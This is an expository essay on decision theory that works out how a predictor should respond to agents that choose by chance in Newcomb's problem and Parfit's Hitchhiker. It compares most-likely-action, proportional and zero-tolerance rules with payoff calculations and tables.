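# How predictors respond to randomizing agents in Parfit's Hitchhiker and Newcomb's problem

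## What are the two problems, and what do they leave unsaid about an agent that randomizes?

Newcomb's problem and Parfit's Hitchhiker are thought experiments in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among actions. In both, someone predicts what the agent will do and grants or withholds a large benefit based on that prediction. Philosophers have argued about such cases since 1969, but mostly about agents that choose one action with certainty. An agent can also choose by flipping a coin or using a random number generator, and the predictor then has to respond to a probability. The standard versions of the problems do not specify this response, though it can be worth a million dollars to the agent at the usual stakes.

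### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it. An agent faces two boxes, a clear one that holds K = $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either M = $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record studied the agent. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and left the box empty if it expected the agent to two-box. The agent chooses afterward, when nothing it does can change the contents.

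| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column the bottom row is better by $1,000, which looks like a conclusive reason to take both boxes. Yet with a reliable predictor, nearly everyone who takes one box gets $1,000,000, while nearly everyone who takes both gets $1,000. In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Gardner gave his *Scientific American* column to Nozick, who had read the letters responding to an earlier column on the paradox. Of the first 148 letters from readers who tried to resolve it, 89 favoured taking only the opaque box, 37 favoured taking both, five proposed ways to cheat, and 17 rejected the set-up.

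The two answers correspond to two theories of choice. Evidential decision theory ranks an action by the payoff the agent should expect given that it takes that action. Taking one box is strong evidence that the box is full, so an agent that follows this theory takes one box. Causal decision theory ranks an action only by what it would cause. The million is already in the box or it isn't, so an agent that follows this theory takes both.

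Evidential and causal decision theory disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) writes R for the probability that the prediction is right, which is the same for people who take one box and people who take two. Under evidential decision theory, one-boxing is then worth R × M and two-boxing K + (1 − R) × M, so one-boxing is worth more when R is above 0.5005. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes at any R.

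### Parfit's Hitchhiker

The second problem comes from Parfit (1984), who used it in *Reasons and Persons* to show that being purely self-interested can be bad for a person by that person's own standards. A man's car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver there, a stranger, and offers a great reward for a lift home, but he can pay only once they arrive. He is "transparent, unable to deceive others": a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", meaning he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once home, he would be worse off for paying, so he would not pay. He spends the night in the desert because he knows this about himself and the stranger can see it.

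Parfit thinks the hitchhiker cannot simply decide to keep his promise, however much that decision would help him. A man who knows that he will not pay cannot decide to pay, and if he can decide to, he was wrong to think he was never self-denying. He would have been better off if he had been disposed to keep promises even when keeping them was worse for him.

Parfit names no sums, nobody's life is at stake, and the stranger needs no special skill, since anyone could tell when this man is lying. In Yudkowsky's later version, *Parfit's Hitchhiker* (2016), the hitchhiker is running out of water and will soon die. The driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for reading honesty in faces, who wants to know whether the hitchhiker can honestly promise to pay him $1,000 from a cash machine in town. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) specifies that the driver detects lies with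 99% accuracy and that being left to die is as bad for the hitchhiker as losing $1,000,000.

The stakes here are theirs, shifted so that death in the desert has value 0. Rescue is worth L = $1,000,000 and payment in town costs c = $1,000. A hitchhiker who reaches town ends with $999,000 after paying, or $1,000,000 after refusing. In both problems value is proportional to money. The cooperative action is the one the predictor rewards, which is taking one box in Newcomb's problem and paying the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker.

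An evidential agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem but refuses to pay in Parfit's Hitchhiker. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that once the agent reaches town, it already knows it is safe, so paying would bring only the bad news of being $1,000 poorer. A causal agent also refuses, because paying now cannot affect whether it was rescued. The driver foresees the refusal in both cases and leaves the agent in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that the case matches a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are clear. Paying the driver corresponds to leaving the $1,000 behind when the million is in plain view.

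### Acting by chance

A mixed strategy is a plan to choose between actions by chance. Let p be the probability of the cooperative action. An agent with p = 1 always cooperates, one with p = 0 never does, and one with p = 0.5 is equally likely to cooperate or not.

An agent's policy is its whole plan, including any probabilities, not the single action it ends up taking. Yudkowsky and Soares use the word for a mapping from observations to actions. For an agent that randomizes, the policy maps observations to probabilities of actions. In these two problems, the policy reduces to the single number p, because the agent facing the opaque box has no evidence about its contents that could change its plan, and the hitchhiker has only one decision to make, in town.

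Some agents randomize in order to learn. A program that always takes the action it currently rates best never finds out whether its ratings of the others are wrong. The textbook chapter *Exploration and Exploitation* describes a common remedy, the ε-greedy strategy, in which the program takes the best-rated action most of the time and a random action otherwise. For an agent that normally cooperates, let the exploration rate ε be the probability that it actually takes the other action, so that p = 1 − ε.

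This ε is smaller than the nominal exploration rate a programmer would set. When the program explores, it chooses evenly among all the actions, including its favourite, so with two actions it picks the favourite in half of its explorations. In a worked answer from a set of *Exercises* on the subject, a program with two actions and a nominal rate of 0.5 picks its favourite with probability 0.75. Likewise, a program with a nominal rate of 2% takes the other action 1% of the time, so its ε here is 0.01 and its p is 0.99.

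### The missing instruction

Suppose that program faces the predictor. The predictor has read its code and knows that p is 0.99, but cannot tell how the random draw will come out. It must fill the box for agents it predicts will take one box, and it is unclear whether this program counts as one. The program will very probably take one box, but it may take two, and studying the code more closely would not settle which.

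An agent that randomizes with p = 0.99 changes the problem even if the predictor was already only 99% accurate, because the two figures measure different things. When Yudkowsky and Soares give the driver 99% accuracy, the error is the driver's, because the driver may misread the face of a hitchhiker who is certain to pay. With p = 0.99, the uncertainty lies in the agent, and it remains however well the predictor reads the agent.

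A predictor's overall accuracy does not fully specify the problem that a randomizing agent faces. One also has to know what the predictor does at each value of p. Neal gives an example in which half of the people who enter take one box with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2. A predictor that tells the groups apart perfectly, and predicts one box for the first group and two for the second, is right 80% of the time, as is an ordinary Newcomb predictor with R = 0.8. But a member of the first group who knows all this can work out that the box is full. For them, the prediction is certain to be right if the draw comes out as one box and certain to be wrong if it comes out as two, whereas the ordinary problem requires the same reliability either way.

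Let q be the probability that the predictor gives the reward to an agent with a given p. If the predictor reads agents without error, the familiar statements of the two problems imply that q is 1 when p = 1 and 0 when p = 0. They don't specify q for values of p in between, and there are three main proposals for what q should be there.

- Under the most-likely-action rule, which Neal mentions as one way of deciding when a prediction counts as correct, the predictor treats the agent as certain to do whatever it is more likely than not to do.
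- Under the proportional rule, which Neal credits to Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, the predictor gives the reward with probability p (in a variant, it gives the fraction p of the reward).
- Under the zero-tolerance rule, which Nozick wrote into his own statement of Newcomb's problem, the predictor withholds the reward from any agent that randomizes at all.

### Settling p before the prediction or after it

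Any comparison of these rules also depends on when the agent settles its probability. Some of the readers whose letters Nozick reviewed noticed that timing matters even without randomizing. They said they would take both boxes if the predictor made its prediction before they had thought about the problem. If it made its prediction after they had begun to think, they would do their best to decide on one box, though a few hoped to change their minds at the last minute, which Nozick said gave the predictor too little credit.

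Causal decision theory supports that distinction. What an agent settles can influence the prediction only if the agent settles it beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a causal agent would eagerly make a binding commitment to take one box if the commitment took effect before the prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a similar position, in which a causal theorist can consider it rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box in advance but irrational to one-box when the time comes.

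The same goes for p. A causal agent that chooses p after the boxes are in place will choose 0, because shifting probability to two-boxing raises its expected winnings whatever the opaque box contains. If it fixes p beforehand, p is one of the facts the predictor reads and responds to. The choice of p then helps cause the reward as well as being evidence of it, so causal and evidential agents do the same calculation and get the same answer. This lets us study the effect of the predictor's rule separately from the dispute between the two theories.

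For that reason, we assume from here on, unless stated otherwise, that the agent fixes p before the prediction and cannot revise it later, and that the predictor knows p but not the result of the draw. A predictor that could foresee the draw would face a different task.

On these terms the agent's expected payoff follows directly from p and q. In Newcomb's problem it is

q × M + (1 − p) × K,

because the agent gets the million with probability q and, separately, picks up the extra thousand whenever its draw comes out as two boxes. For the hitchhiker it is

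q × (L − p × c),

because the rescue comes with probability q and, once in town, the hitchhiker pays with probability p. For an agent with p = 0.99 the first expression comes to q × $1,000,000 plus $10, and the second to q × $999,010. Nearly all the money rides on q, the quantity that the standard statements leave blank for such an agent.

Apart from the amounts, the two expressions differ in whether the agent always gets to act. In Newcomb's problem, the agent makes its draw even when the opaque box is empty, so an agent with p = 0.99 takes both boxes one time in a hundred regardless of the predictor's rule. The hitchhiker makes its draw only if the driver has taken it to town. If the driver leaves it in the desert, neither of them sees whether it would have paid.

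## What happens when the predictor goes by the agent's most likely action?

A predictor that can only fill the box or leave it empty, and that wants to be right as often as possible, will follow the most-likely-action rule. Suppose the agent takes one box with probability p. If the predictor fills the box, it is right with probability p, and if it leaves the box empty, it is right with probability 1 − p. Filling the box is the better guess whenever p is above one half. So q, the probability of the reward, is 1 above one half and 0 below it, and the agent's expected payoff in Newcomb's problem is

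M + K(1 − p) if p is above one half, and K(1 − p) otherwise.

As long as ε is below one half, the predictor fills the box for an agent that normally takes one box, even when the agent explores and takes both. The agent therefore expects M + Kε. At ε = 1% this is $1,000,010, which is $10 more than an agent that always takes one box expects.

If an ε-greedy program rates one-boxing best, the predictor fills its box at any nominal exploration rate below 100%, because the program's ε is half the nominal rate and so stays below one half. At a nominal rate of 2%, a program that rates two-boxing best has p = 0.01, so the predictor leaves its box empty. Its expected payoff is $990, which is $10 less than that of an agent that always takes both boxes.

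### How close to one half should the agent go?

The payoff rises toward $1,000,500 as p falls toward one half. At exactly one half, the payoff depends on how the predictor treats a tie. In a footnote, Neal would count a one-box prediction as correct if p is at least one half and a two-box prediction as correct if p is at most one half. Both predictions are then correct at exactly one half, so a predictor trying to be correct could make either one.

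If the predictor fills the box in a tie, p = 0.5 is the best choice, with an expected payoff of $1,000,500. If it treats a tie as two-boxing, the expected payoff at p = 0.5 is only $500, and there is no best p. Because the payoff drops suddenly at one half, the agent can improve on any p above one half by choosing one slightly closer to it. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents whose surroundings respond to their policies. It points out that a best policy always exists if outcomes vary continuously with the policy, but may not exist if outcomes jump.

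An agent whose randomizing device is imprecise does have a best choice. Suppose the device misses the intended probability by up to one percentage point, with every error in that range equally likely, and the predictor sees the actual probability. The agent should then aim for a 0.51 probability of one-boxing, for an expected $1,000,490. Aiming lower would earn it at most a few dollars more and would put the million at risk.

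Game theorists study a general version of this situation, in which one player commits to a mixed strategy and a second player chooses the best reply to it. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that the player who commits does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game with simultaneous moves. Here the agent commits, and the predictor, who only wants to be right, replies. With simultaneous moves, the agent would take both boxes, the predictor would expect that, and the agent would get $1,000. Committing to one box raises this to $1,000,000. Committing to a mixture adds at most $500, so randomizing accounts for very little of the gain.

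### *Cheating Omega*

The forum essay *Cheating Omega* presents that last $500 as a way to beat the predictor. Its narrator faces Omega, a superintelligence that has played the game many times and has never been wrong. The narrator has committed to flip two quantum coins with a phone app after Omega makes the offer, then take both boxes if both land tails and one box otherwise, so p = 0.75. Omega has to decide whether to fill the box before the coins land, so its best prediction is that the narrator will take one box. The narrator compares this to drawing sweets from an urn that holds three purple ones for each yellow one. The most accurate forecast for the next four draws is purple every time, even though about one in four will be yellow.

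Three of the four equally likely results pay $1,000,000 and the fourth pays $1,001,000, for an average of $1,000,250. The narrator concludes that something is wrong with any decision theory that recommends one-boxing without first committing to the coins. (An ε-greedy program that favours one-boxing and has a nominal rate of 0.5 would earn the same amount without trying to cheat anyone.)

The narrator describes the coins using the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which both results of a flip occur, each in its own branch of the universe. But the argument only needs randomness that the predictor has no access to. An ordinary random-number algorithm would not be enough, since a sufficiently capable predictor could run it and get the same numbers.

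In the essay's next version of the problem, Omega is less reliable. It forms its prediction as before, then rolls a hundred-sided die and reverses the prediction if one particular number comes up. Against agents that act with certainty, this Omega is right 99% of the time. The narrator has a 0.99 probability of facing a full box, with an expected payoff of $1,000,250, and a 0.01 probability of facing an empty one, with an expected payoff of $250. The overall expected payoff is $990,250. The essay includes the same calculation for an Omega that is right 50.1% of the time and for one that flips a coin.

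| Omega's reliability | Always one box | Two coin flips | Always both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,250 | $1,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $990,250 | $11,000 |
| 50.1% | $501,000 | $501,250 | $500,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $500,250 | $501,000 |

The coins add $250 to one-boxing in every row, because two tails bring the extra thousand whether or not the opaque box is full.

### Does private randomness stop the problem from being "Newcomblike"?

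The essay's boldest claim is that "Given quantum dice, Newcomb's problem is not Newcomblike." The argument is that randomizing with probabilities near one half gains almost $500 over one-boxing, however well Omega predicts, and that two-boxing against a coin-flipping Omega also gains $500. If the two gains matched, the agent with dice might seem to have reduced Omega to guessing.

The essay mistakenly puts two-boxing against the coin-flipping Omega at $500,500. The correct figure is $501,000, as in the table, because two-boxing gains the full $1,000 there, which is twice the most that randomizing can gain.

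Omega's reliability still matters to an agent that can randomize. If R is the probability that Omega does not reverse its prediction, one-boxing with probability just above one half is worth almost R × M + $500, while two-boxing is worth (1 − R) × M + $1,000. Randomizing is therefore worth more when R is above 0.50025, and two-boxing is worth more when R is below it. For an agent that can't randomize, the threshold is 0.5005.

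The claim also fails on the usual meaning of "Newcomblike". Bell and colleagues call a problem Newcomblike if outcomes depend directly on the agent's policy as well as on what the agent actually does. Under the most-likely-action rule, they do. An agent that lowers p from 0.51 to 0.49 takes both boxes only slightly more often, yet it loses almost the whole million. The coin-flipping Omega is the only predictor for which p has no effect on the contents of the box.

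Private randomness may be what makes the problem Newcomblike in this sense. Bell and colleagues observe that in most versions the predictor foresees the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomize unpredictably. They can model those versions as an ordinary decision process, in which outcomes depend on actions alone. If the agent has private randomness, the predictor can base its prediction only on the agent's policy. The essay is right, more narrowly, that as long as p stays above one half, the box is full and the agent gains by taking both boxes more often.

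### Has the agent changed the problem?

Several commenters objected to the essay's premise. One wrote that the narrator had changed the problem to suit themselves rather than cheated Omega. This commenter argued that once the agent's behaviour is uncertain, the problem also has to specify how Omega responds to that uncertainty. Another held that Omega by definition foresees the choice, even one made by rolling dice, so a predictor that dice can defeat is not Omega.

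The essay answers by distinguishing two games. In Game A, Omega knows the entire future of a many-worlds universe. It foresees both results of each coin flip, but it can fill the box only once, before the branches divide, so it does best by matching what happens in the larger share of branches. In Game B, Omega only predicts much better than chance, and the agent has a randomizer that Omega cannot predict. According to the essay, any predictor that could physically exist would be in Omega's position in Game B, and a decision theory should be able to handle that case.

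That is a good reason to study the game, but it doesn't fully answer the first commenter. In the essay's version of the problem, the predictor has never been wrong. A predictor that always picks the most likely action will be wrong a quarter of the time about people who flip two coins. Its record can be perfect only if nobody has tried the coins before, or if people score its predictions against p, as in Neal's footnote, rather than against the action.

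The $250 gain also depends on Omega caring only about being right, which the original problem does not specify. If Omega instead leaves the box empty for anyone who flips coins, the agent loses a million dollars, so always taking one box is the better plan when the chance of this is more than 1 in 4,000.

If many people use dice, each gains at most $500, but together they spoil the track record that gives later players a reason to trust Omega. If everyone chose p = 0.51, Omega would predict correctly only 51% of the time. A newcomer could not tell from this whether Omega was a poor predictor or the earlier players were hard to predict.

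At the end of the story, Omega notices the app and tells the narrator that it uses a different procedure, in which it predicts by flipping a quantum coin and destroys the universe whenever it is wrong. In the branches that survive, the box is full exactly when the narrator takes one box. Counting only those branches, the two-flip plan pays $1,000,000 in three cases and $1,000 in the fourth, an average of $750,250. The narrator gives up on the coins, which were profitable only while the reward depended on their odds and not on how they landed, and takes one box.

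### The hitchhiker who usually pays

A driver who follows the same rule rescues the hitchhiker if the hitchhiker is more likely than not to pay. The hitchhiker's expected payoff is

L − pc if p is above one half, and 0 otherwise.

A hitchhiker who refuses to pay with probability ε = 1% has an expected payoff of $999,010, compared with $999,000 for one who is certain to pay. The gain is cε, where c is the $1,000 payment, and it has the same form in Newcomb's problem. A hitchhiker who flips two coins and refuses only if both land heads would expect $999,250, and the expected payoff approaches $999,500 as the probability of refusing approaches one half.

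An agent in Newcomb's problem who takes only the opaque box with probability below one half expects between $500 and $1,000, all from the clear box. Within that range, the agent does best by always taking both boxes. A hitchhiker who pays with probability below one half gets nothing.

In Parfit's Hitchhiker, whatever the hitchhiker saves comes at the driver's expense. When p is just above one half, the driver collects little more than $500 per rescue on average. This would not matter to a driver who only wanted to predict correctly. But Yudkowsky's driver takes the hitchhiker to town only if doing so is in the driver's own interest, and the cost of the trip could lead such a driver to require a different minimum p.

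### Raising the threshold

The predictor could use a cut-off other than one half. Under a threshold rule, it gives the reward if p is at least t. An agent that normally cooperates can explore at any rate up to 1 − t and still get the reward, but at any higher rate it loses the reward completely. Among the values of p that earn the reward, the lowest pays most, so the best p is t. It is worth M + K(1 − t) in Newcomb's problem and L − tc to the hitchhiker. A best p always exists because the predictor accepts an agent that is exactly at the threshold.

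| Threshold t | Highest safe ε | Best payoff, Newcomb's problem | Best payoff, hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | $1,000,500 | $999,500 |
| 0.9 | 10% | $1,000,100 | $999,100 |
| 0.99 | 1% | $1,000,010 | $999,010 |
| 0.9995 | 0.05% | $1,000,000.50 | $999,000.50 |

The figure in the last row comes from the replies to *Cheating Omega*. One commenter proposed that Omega leave the box empty unless the agent will take one box with probability 1. Someone objected that nobody could meet that standard, since there is always some chance of dying before choosing. The first commenter then changed the requirement to more than 99.95%.

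With that requirement, randomizing gains the agent very little. The agent may take both boxes up to about once in 2,000 games, which earns it 50 cents per game on average. (Because the requirement is "greater than", the agent can approach 50 cents but never reach it, as with the $500 earlier.) The program with ε = 0.01 now explores far too often. It expects $10 in Newcomb's problem, and as a hitchhiker it stays in the desert. To meet the requirement, it would have to cut its nominal exploration rate from 2% to below 0.1%. As t approaches 1, the allowed exploration rate approaches zero.

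An agent can benefit from setting p below 1 only if it knows where the threshold t is. Suppose it knows that t lies between 0.5 and 1 and considers every value in that range equally likely. At p = 0.99 it has a 98% chance of meeting the threshold in Newcomb's problem, so it expects $980,010, nearly $20,000 less than if it always took one box. Each percentage point of exploration adds $10 to its expected winnings but reduces its expected share of the million by about $20,000, so the best p is 1. If the agent considers every threshold from 0 to 1 equally likely, its chance of the reward is p, as under the proportional rule.

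## What happens when the reward is in proportion to the agent's probability of cooperating?

Under the proportional rule, the predictor uses its own random device to fill the box with probability q = p, where p is the probability that the agent takes one box.

The proportional rule comes from a parenthesis in Aaronson's blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, which warns readers that they can't escape the problem by flipping a coin. The post mainly defends one-boxing on other grounds. Aaronson gives the same derivation in *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, to a student who asked why a coin flip wouldn't work.

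### The four cases

The predictor's device and the agent's draw each have two possible outcomes, so there are four cases. The last column shows what each case adds to the expected payoff of a program with p = 0.99.

| Opaque box | Agent takes | Probability | Payoff | Share of the total at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | One box | p² | M | $980,100.00 |
| Full | Both boxes | p(1 − p) | M + K | $9,909.90 |
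| Empty | One box | (1 − p)p | 0 | $0.00 |
| Empty | Both boxes | (1 − p)² | K | $0.10 |

The third case pays nothing, so Aaronson writes only three terms:

p²M + p(1 − p)(M + K) + (1 − p)²K.

The terms in M add up to pM, because p² + p(1 − p) = p. The terms in K add up to (1 − p)K in the same way. The expected payoff is therefore

pM + (1 − p)K.

This is a weighted average of the $1,000,000 that an agent that always one-boxes gets and the $1,000 that an agent that always two-boxes gets. On average, the randomizing agent does as well as if it had flipped its coin before meeting the predictor to decide which of those two agents to be.

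The program with ε = 0.01 expects $990,010. Exploring costs it ε(M − K) = $9,990, whereas under the most-likely-action rule it gained $10. The loss is proportional to ε, so any exploration lowers the expected payoff, but there is no threshold at which the payoff drops suddenly. Someone who flips two coins and takes both boxes only on two tails expects $750,250, about a quarter of a million dollars less than someone who always takes one box.

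A program that rates two-boxing best, however, gains from randomizing. With p = 0.01, its expected payoff is $10,990, compared with $1,000 if it were certain to two-box. Nearly all of the $10,990 comes from the 1% chance of a full box.

### "The same paradox as before"

Aaronson concludes that the coin-flipper faces "the same paradox as before" because, as he explains in the lecture, p = 1 maximizes the agent's earnings. That is the evidential half of the paradox. The causal half appears if the agent chooses p after the boxes are in place.

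Let x be that agent's confidence that the opaque box is full. A causal agent values each p at xM + (1 − p)K, with x fixed, so it prefers p = 0 as before. An evidential agent treats its own p as evidence about the box, so it replaces x with p, which gives Aaronson's formula, and prefers p = 1. Neal notes both recommendations and says they preserve the point of Newcomb's problem.

Under the proportional rule, the expected payoff is linear in p, the agent's probability of cooperating, so it is highest at p = 0 or p = 1. Each decision theory therefore recommends the same action whether or not the agent can randomize. The most-likely-action rule preserves less of the original problem, because evidential decision theory then recommends a p just above one half, which wasn't an option in the original.

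This remains true if the predictor is unreliable. Suppose it makes its forecast by the proportional rule and then reverses it with probability 1 − R. The chance of a full box now rises linearly from 1 − R at p = 0 to R at p = 1, so the agent only needs to compare those two options. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when R is above 0.5005, the usual threshold for an agent that can't randomize. Under the most-likely-action rule, being able to randomize lowered that threshold to 0.50025. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a predictor whose response is also linear in p and equals p at full accuracy.

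### What the predictor gives up

Aaronson's predictor has never been wrong, but it could not keep that record if people chose by flipping coins. If an agent cooperates with probability p, the predictor's forecast matches the agent's action with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 98.02% at p = 0.99 and, as Neal points out, can be as low as one half.

A commenter on *Dude, it's like you read my mind* asked whether a coin would defeat the predictor for this reason. Aaronson agreed that the predictor couldn't be fully accurate but said it didn't need to be, because it could still make the agent's expected payoff highest at p = 1. Another commenter thought that quantum randomness would lead an exact copy of a person to choose differently. Aaronson answered that the predictor only has to calculate the probabilities. He acknowledged that learning the quantum state of someone's brain might be impossible,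 since physics forbids copying an unknown quantum state.

These replies show that a predictor could keep the paradox intact when agents randomize, but not that it would. Aaronson writes as though the proportional rule followed from the original set-up, which doesn't specify how the predictor responds to randomizing agents. A predictor designed only for accuracy would predict the agent's most likely action. Against an agent with p = 0.75, it would be right 75% of the time, compared with 62.5% under the proportional rule.

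When Aaronson tells the student that randomness doesn't change the fundamental nature of the paradox, he assumes a predictor that rewards the agent in proportion to p, its probability of cooperating. Such a predictor is plausible, because it could follow this rule without calculating p, by simulating the agent once with fresh random numbers and acting on the result.

### A chance of the million, or a share of it

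In this variant of the rule, the predictor always puts the fraction p of the million in the box, instead of putting in the whole million with probability p. An agent with p = 0.99 therefore finds $990,000 there every time. The agent's expected payoff is again pM + (1 − p)K, because receiving pM for certain has the same expected value as receiving M with probability p.

Outcomes vary far more when the agent gets a chance at the full reward than when it gets a share of it. With p = 0.99, the agent that gets a share ends with either $990,000 or $991,000. The agent that gets a chance usually ends with at least $1,000,000, but one time in a hundred the opaque box is empty and it ends with $1,000 or nothing. The standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically fall from their average, is about $99.50 for the share and $99,500 for the chance.

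The analysis so far has assumed that value is proportional to money, so only averages mattered. A risk-averse agent, one that would take a somewhat smaller certain sum over a gamble with a higher average, prefers the share version. Suppose the agent has no other money and values a sum by its square root, so that $1,000,000 is worth only twice as much to it as $250,000. At p = 0.99, it values the chance version the same as a certain $980,116 and the share version the same as a certain $990,010 (to the nearest dollar). Exploring 1% of the time costs this agent nearly $20,000 in the chance version and about half that in the share version.

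Neal also assumes that value is proportional to money, and says one could adjust the sums in the boxes to fit other attitudes. That works for the chance version, where the agent can only end up with one of four amounts. In the share version, the amount in the box changes with p, so one would have to adjust the amount for every possible share as well.

An agent that always takes one box gets exactly $1,000,000 in both versions, so the choice between them matters only to agents that randomize.

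### The hitchhiker's payoff is a curve

A driver who follows the proportional rule takes the hitchhiker to town with probability p. (The share version makes little sense here, because a hitchhiker driven 99% of the way may still die in the desert.) Putting q = p into the hitchhiker's expected payoff, q(L − pc), gives

pL − p²c.

A hitchhiker who refuses to pay with probability ε = 1% has an expected payoff of $989,019.90. One who is certain to pay gets $999,000, so the exploration costs $9,980.10, almost the same as in Newcomb's problem. In general, the loss is ε(L − 2c) + ε²c, where L is the value of being rescued and c is the payment.

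When ε is small, the second term hardly matters, and the sign of the first depends on whether L is more or less than 2c. To see where the 2 comes from, suppose a hitchhiker who was certain to pay starts refusing with probability ε. They lose about ε of their rescues, each worth L − c after payment, but in about ε of cases they get the ride and keep the c dollars. This leaves them worse off if L − c is larger than c. Certain payment is therefore the best plan only if the ride is worth at least twice the payment.

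If L is less than 2c, the expected payoff peaks at p = L/(2c), where it equals L²/(4c). For example, if the ride is worth L = $1,500 and costs c = $1,000, the best p is 0.75, which yields an expected $562.50, while always paying yields $500. The table compares this hitchhiker with an agent in Newcomb's problem with the same two sums, M = $1,500 and K = $1,000.

| p | Newcomb's problem | Hitchhiker |
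|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000.00 | $0.00 |
| 0.25 | $1,125.00 | $312.50 |
| 0.5 | $1,250.00 | $500.00 |
| 0.75 | $1,375.00 | $562.50 |
| 0.9 | $1,450.00 | $540.00 |
| 1 | $1,500.00 | $500.00 |

The agent in Newcomb's problem does better as p increases. When L is 1.5 times c, the hitchhiker does as well by paying with probability 0.5 as by always paying, and better with any probability in between. Randomizing can make even a ride worth less than its price worth having. If L is $800 and c is $1,000, a hitchhiker who always pays loses $200, but one who pays with probability 0.4 expects to gain $160.

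In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the hitchhiker's life is worth a thousand times the payment, so the formula L/(2c) gives a peak at p = 500. Since p can't exceed 1, the payoff rises all the way to p = 1, and the hitchhiker still does best by being certain to pay. But in Parfit's original story, the hitchhiker risks only a night in the desert, so L could easily be less than 2c, which would put the peak below p = 1.

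### Why the two problems come apart

The difference arises because the agent in Newcomb's problem always makes its random draw, while the hitchhiker makes one only if rescued. A low p makes the hitchhiker less likely to be rescued and, if rescued, less likely to pay, so the hitchhiker's expected payoff includes a p² term.

The algebra supports the match that Yudkowsky and Soares saw between the hitchhiker's problem and Newcomb's problem with clear boxes. Suppose an agent always takes the thousand if it sees an empty box, and randomizes only if it sees the million. Its expected payoff under the proportional rule is K + pM − p²K. Apart from the constant K, this is the hitchhiker's payoff with M in place of L and K in place of c. It is p(1 − p)K more than the payoff with an opaque box, because an agent that can't see inside the box sometimes leaves the thousand behind when the box is empty.

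If the hitchhiker always faced the choice of whether to pay, the curve would become a straight line. Suppose the driver sells supplies instead of a ride, hands over a fraction p of them, and asks for the full price c afterward. The buyer always has the chance to refuse, so the expected value is pL − pc. With L = $1,500 and c = $1,000, paying with probability 0.75 is worth $375, and certain payment is again the best plan. For the hitchhiker, then, receiving a fraction p of the reward would have a different expected value from receiving all of it with probability p.

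The hitchhiker's formula also appears in a puzzle about memory. A driver passes two identical intersections and can't remember at either one whether it is the first or the second. Turning off at the first is worth 0, turning off at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a forum essay, uses p² + 4p(1 − p) as the expected payoff of a plan made at the start, where p is the probability of continuing at each intersection. This equals pL − p²c with L = 4 and c = 3. Continuing at the first intersection corresponds to being rescued, and continuing at the second corresponds to paying. The best p is two thirds, which is worth about 1.33, while always continuing is worth 1.

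The essay describes reasoning that would lead the forgetful driver to abandon this plan along the way. If the driver reaches an intersection and believes with probability α that it is the first, the payoff seems to be α[p² + 4p(1 − p)] + (1 − α)[p + 4(1 − p)], which generally favours a different p. Aumann and his co-authors, whose paper the essay discusses, reject that calculation for the forgetful driver. A hitchhiker in town, however, knows that the rescue has already happened, so α is 0, the payoff is 4 − 3p, and the best p is 0. A hitchhiker can therefore benefit from p = L/(2c) only by fixing it before the driver decides whether to rescue them.

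## What happens when the predictor punishes any randomization?

In the first endnote to the 1969 paper that introduced Newcomb's problem, Nozick stipulated that if the being predicts that the agent will "consciously randomize", it leaves the opaque box empty. His examples were flipping a coin, or deciding to do one thing if the next object the agent happens to see is blue and the other if it isn't.

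Nozick's being therefore has three possible forecasts: one box, both boxes, or a random choice. Only the first earns the million.

### What counts as randomizing?

When Nozick restated the problem in Gardner's column in 1974, he moved the clause into the main text and dropped the word "consciously", so the box stays empty if the being predicts that you will "base your choice on some random event". In Math Lair's *Newcomb's Paradox*, a popular retelling, the box is empty for anyone expected to avoid making a choice, such as by flipping a coin. In the strictest version, proposed in the replies to *Cheating Omega*, Omega leaves the box empty unless p is exactly 1.

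All of these versions penalize a coin flip, but they differ in how they treat other agents. If the agent's plan depends on the colour of the next object it sees, a predictor that knows what is in the room can tell what the agent will do. Nozick's being leaves the box empty anyway, because the agent is letting something it doesn't yet know decide for it. In a similar example from Neal, you take one box if the digits of your phone number add up to an even number. You probably don't know whether they do until you add them, but anyone who has the number can work it out. The commenter who wanted p to be 1 explained that p meant the probability as Omega judges it, from its nearly complete knowledge of the agent's brain and surroundings. That Omega would fill the box if it could foresee that the colour or the digits would lead the agent to take one box.

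It is hard to say whether an ε-greedy program randomizes "consciously". If the word refers to awareness, the endnote doesn't cover a program that isn't aware of anything, and Nozick doesn't specify how the being responds to one. If it means that chance is a deliberate part of how the agent decides, the endnote does cover the program, since a programmer put the random draw there on purpose. The 1974 wording is easier to apply, because the program consults a random number every time, even when it then takes the action it rates highest, so its choice always depends on a random event.

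Suppose someone always means to take one box, but one time in a hundred their hand slips and they take both. Their p is 0.99, the same as the program's. But they aren't basing their choice on anything random, so Nozick's being would presumably predict one box.

| How the agent chooses | Endnote (1969) | Restatement (1974) | Requirement that p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin the predictor can't foresee | Empty | Empty | Empty |
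| Takes one box if the next object is blue, as the predictor knows it will be | Empty | Probably empty | Full |
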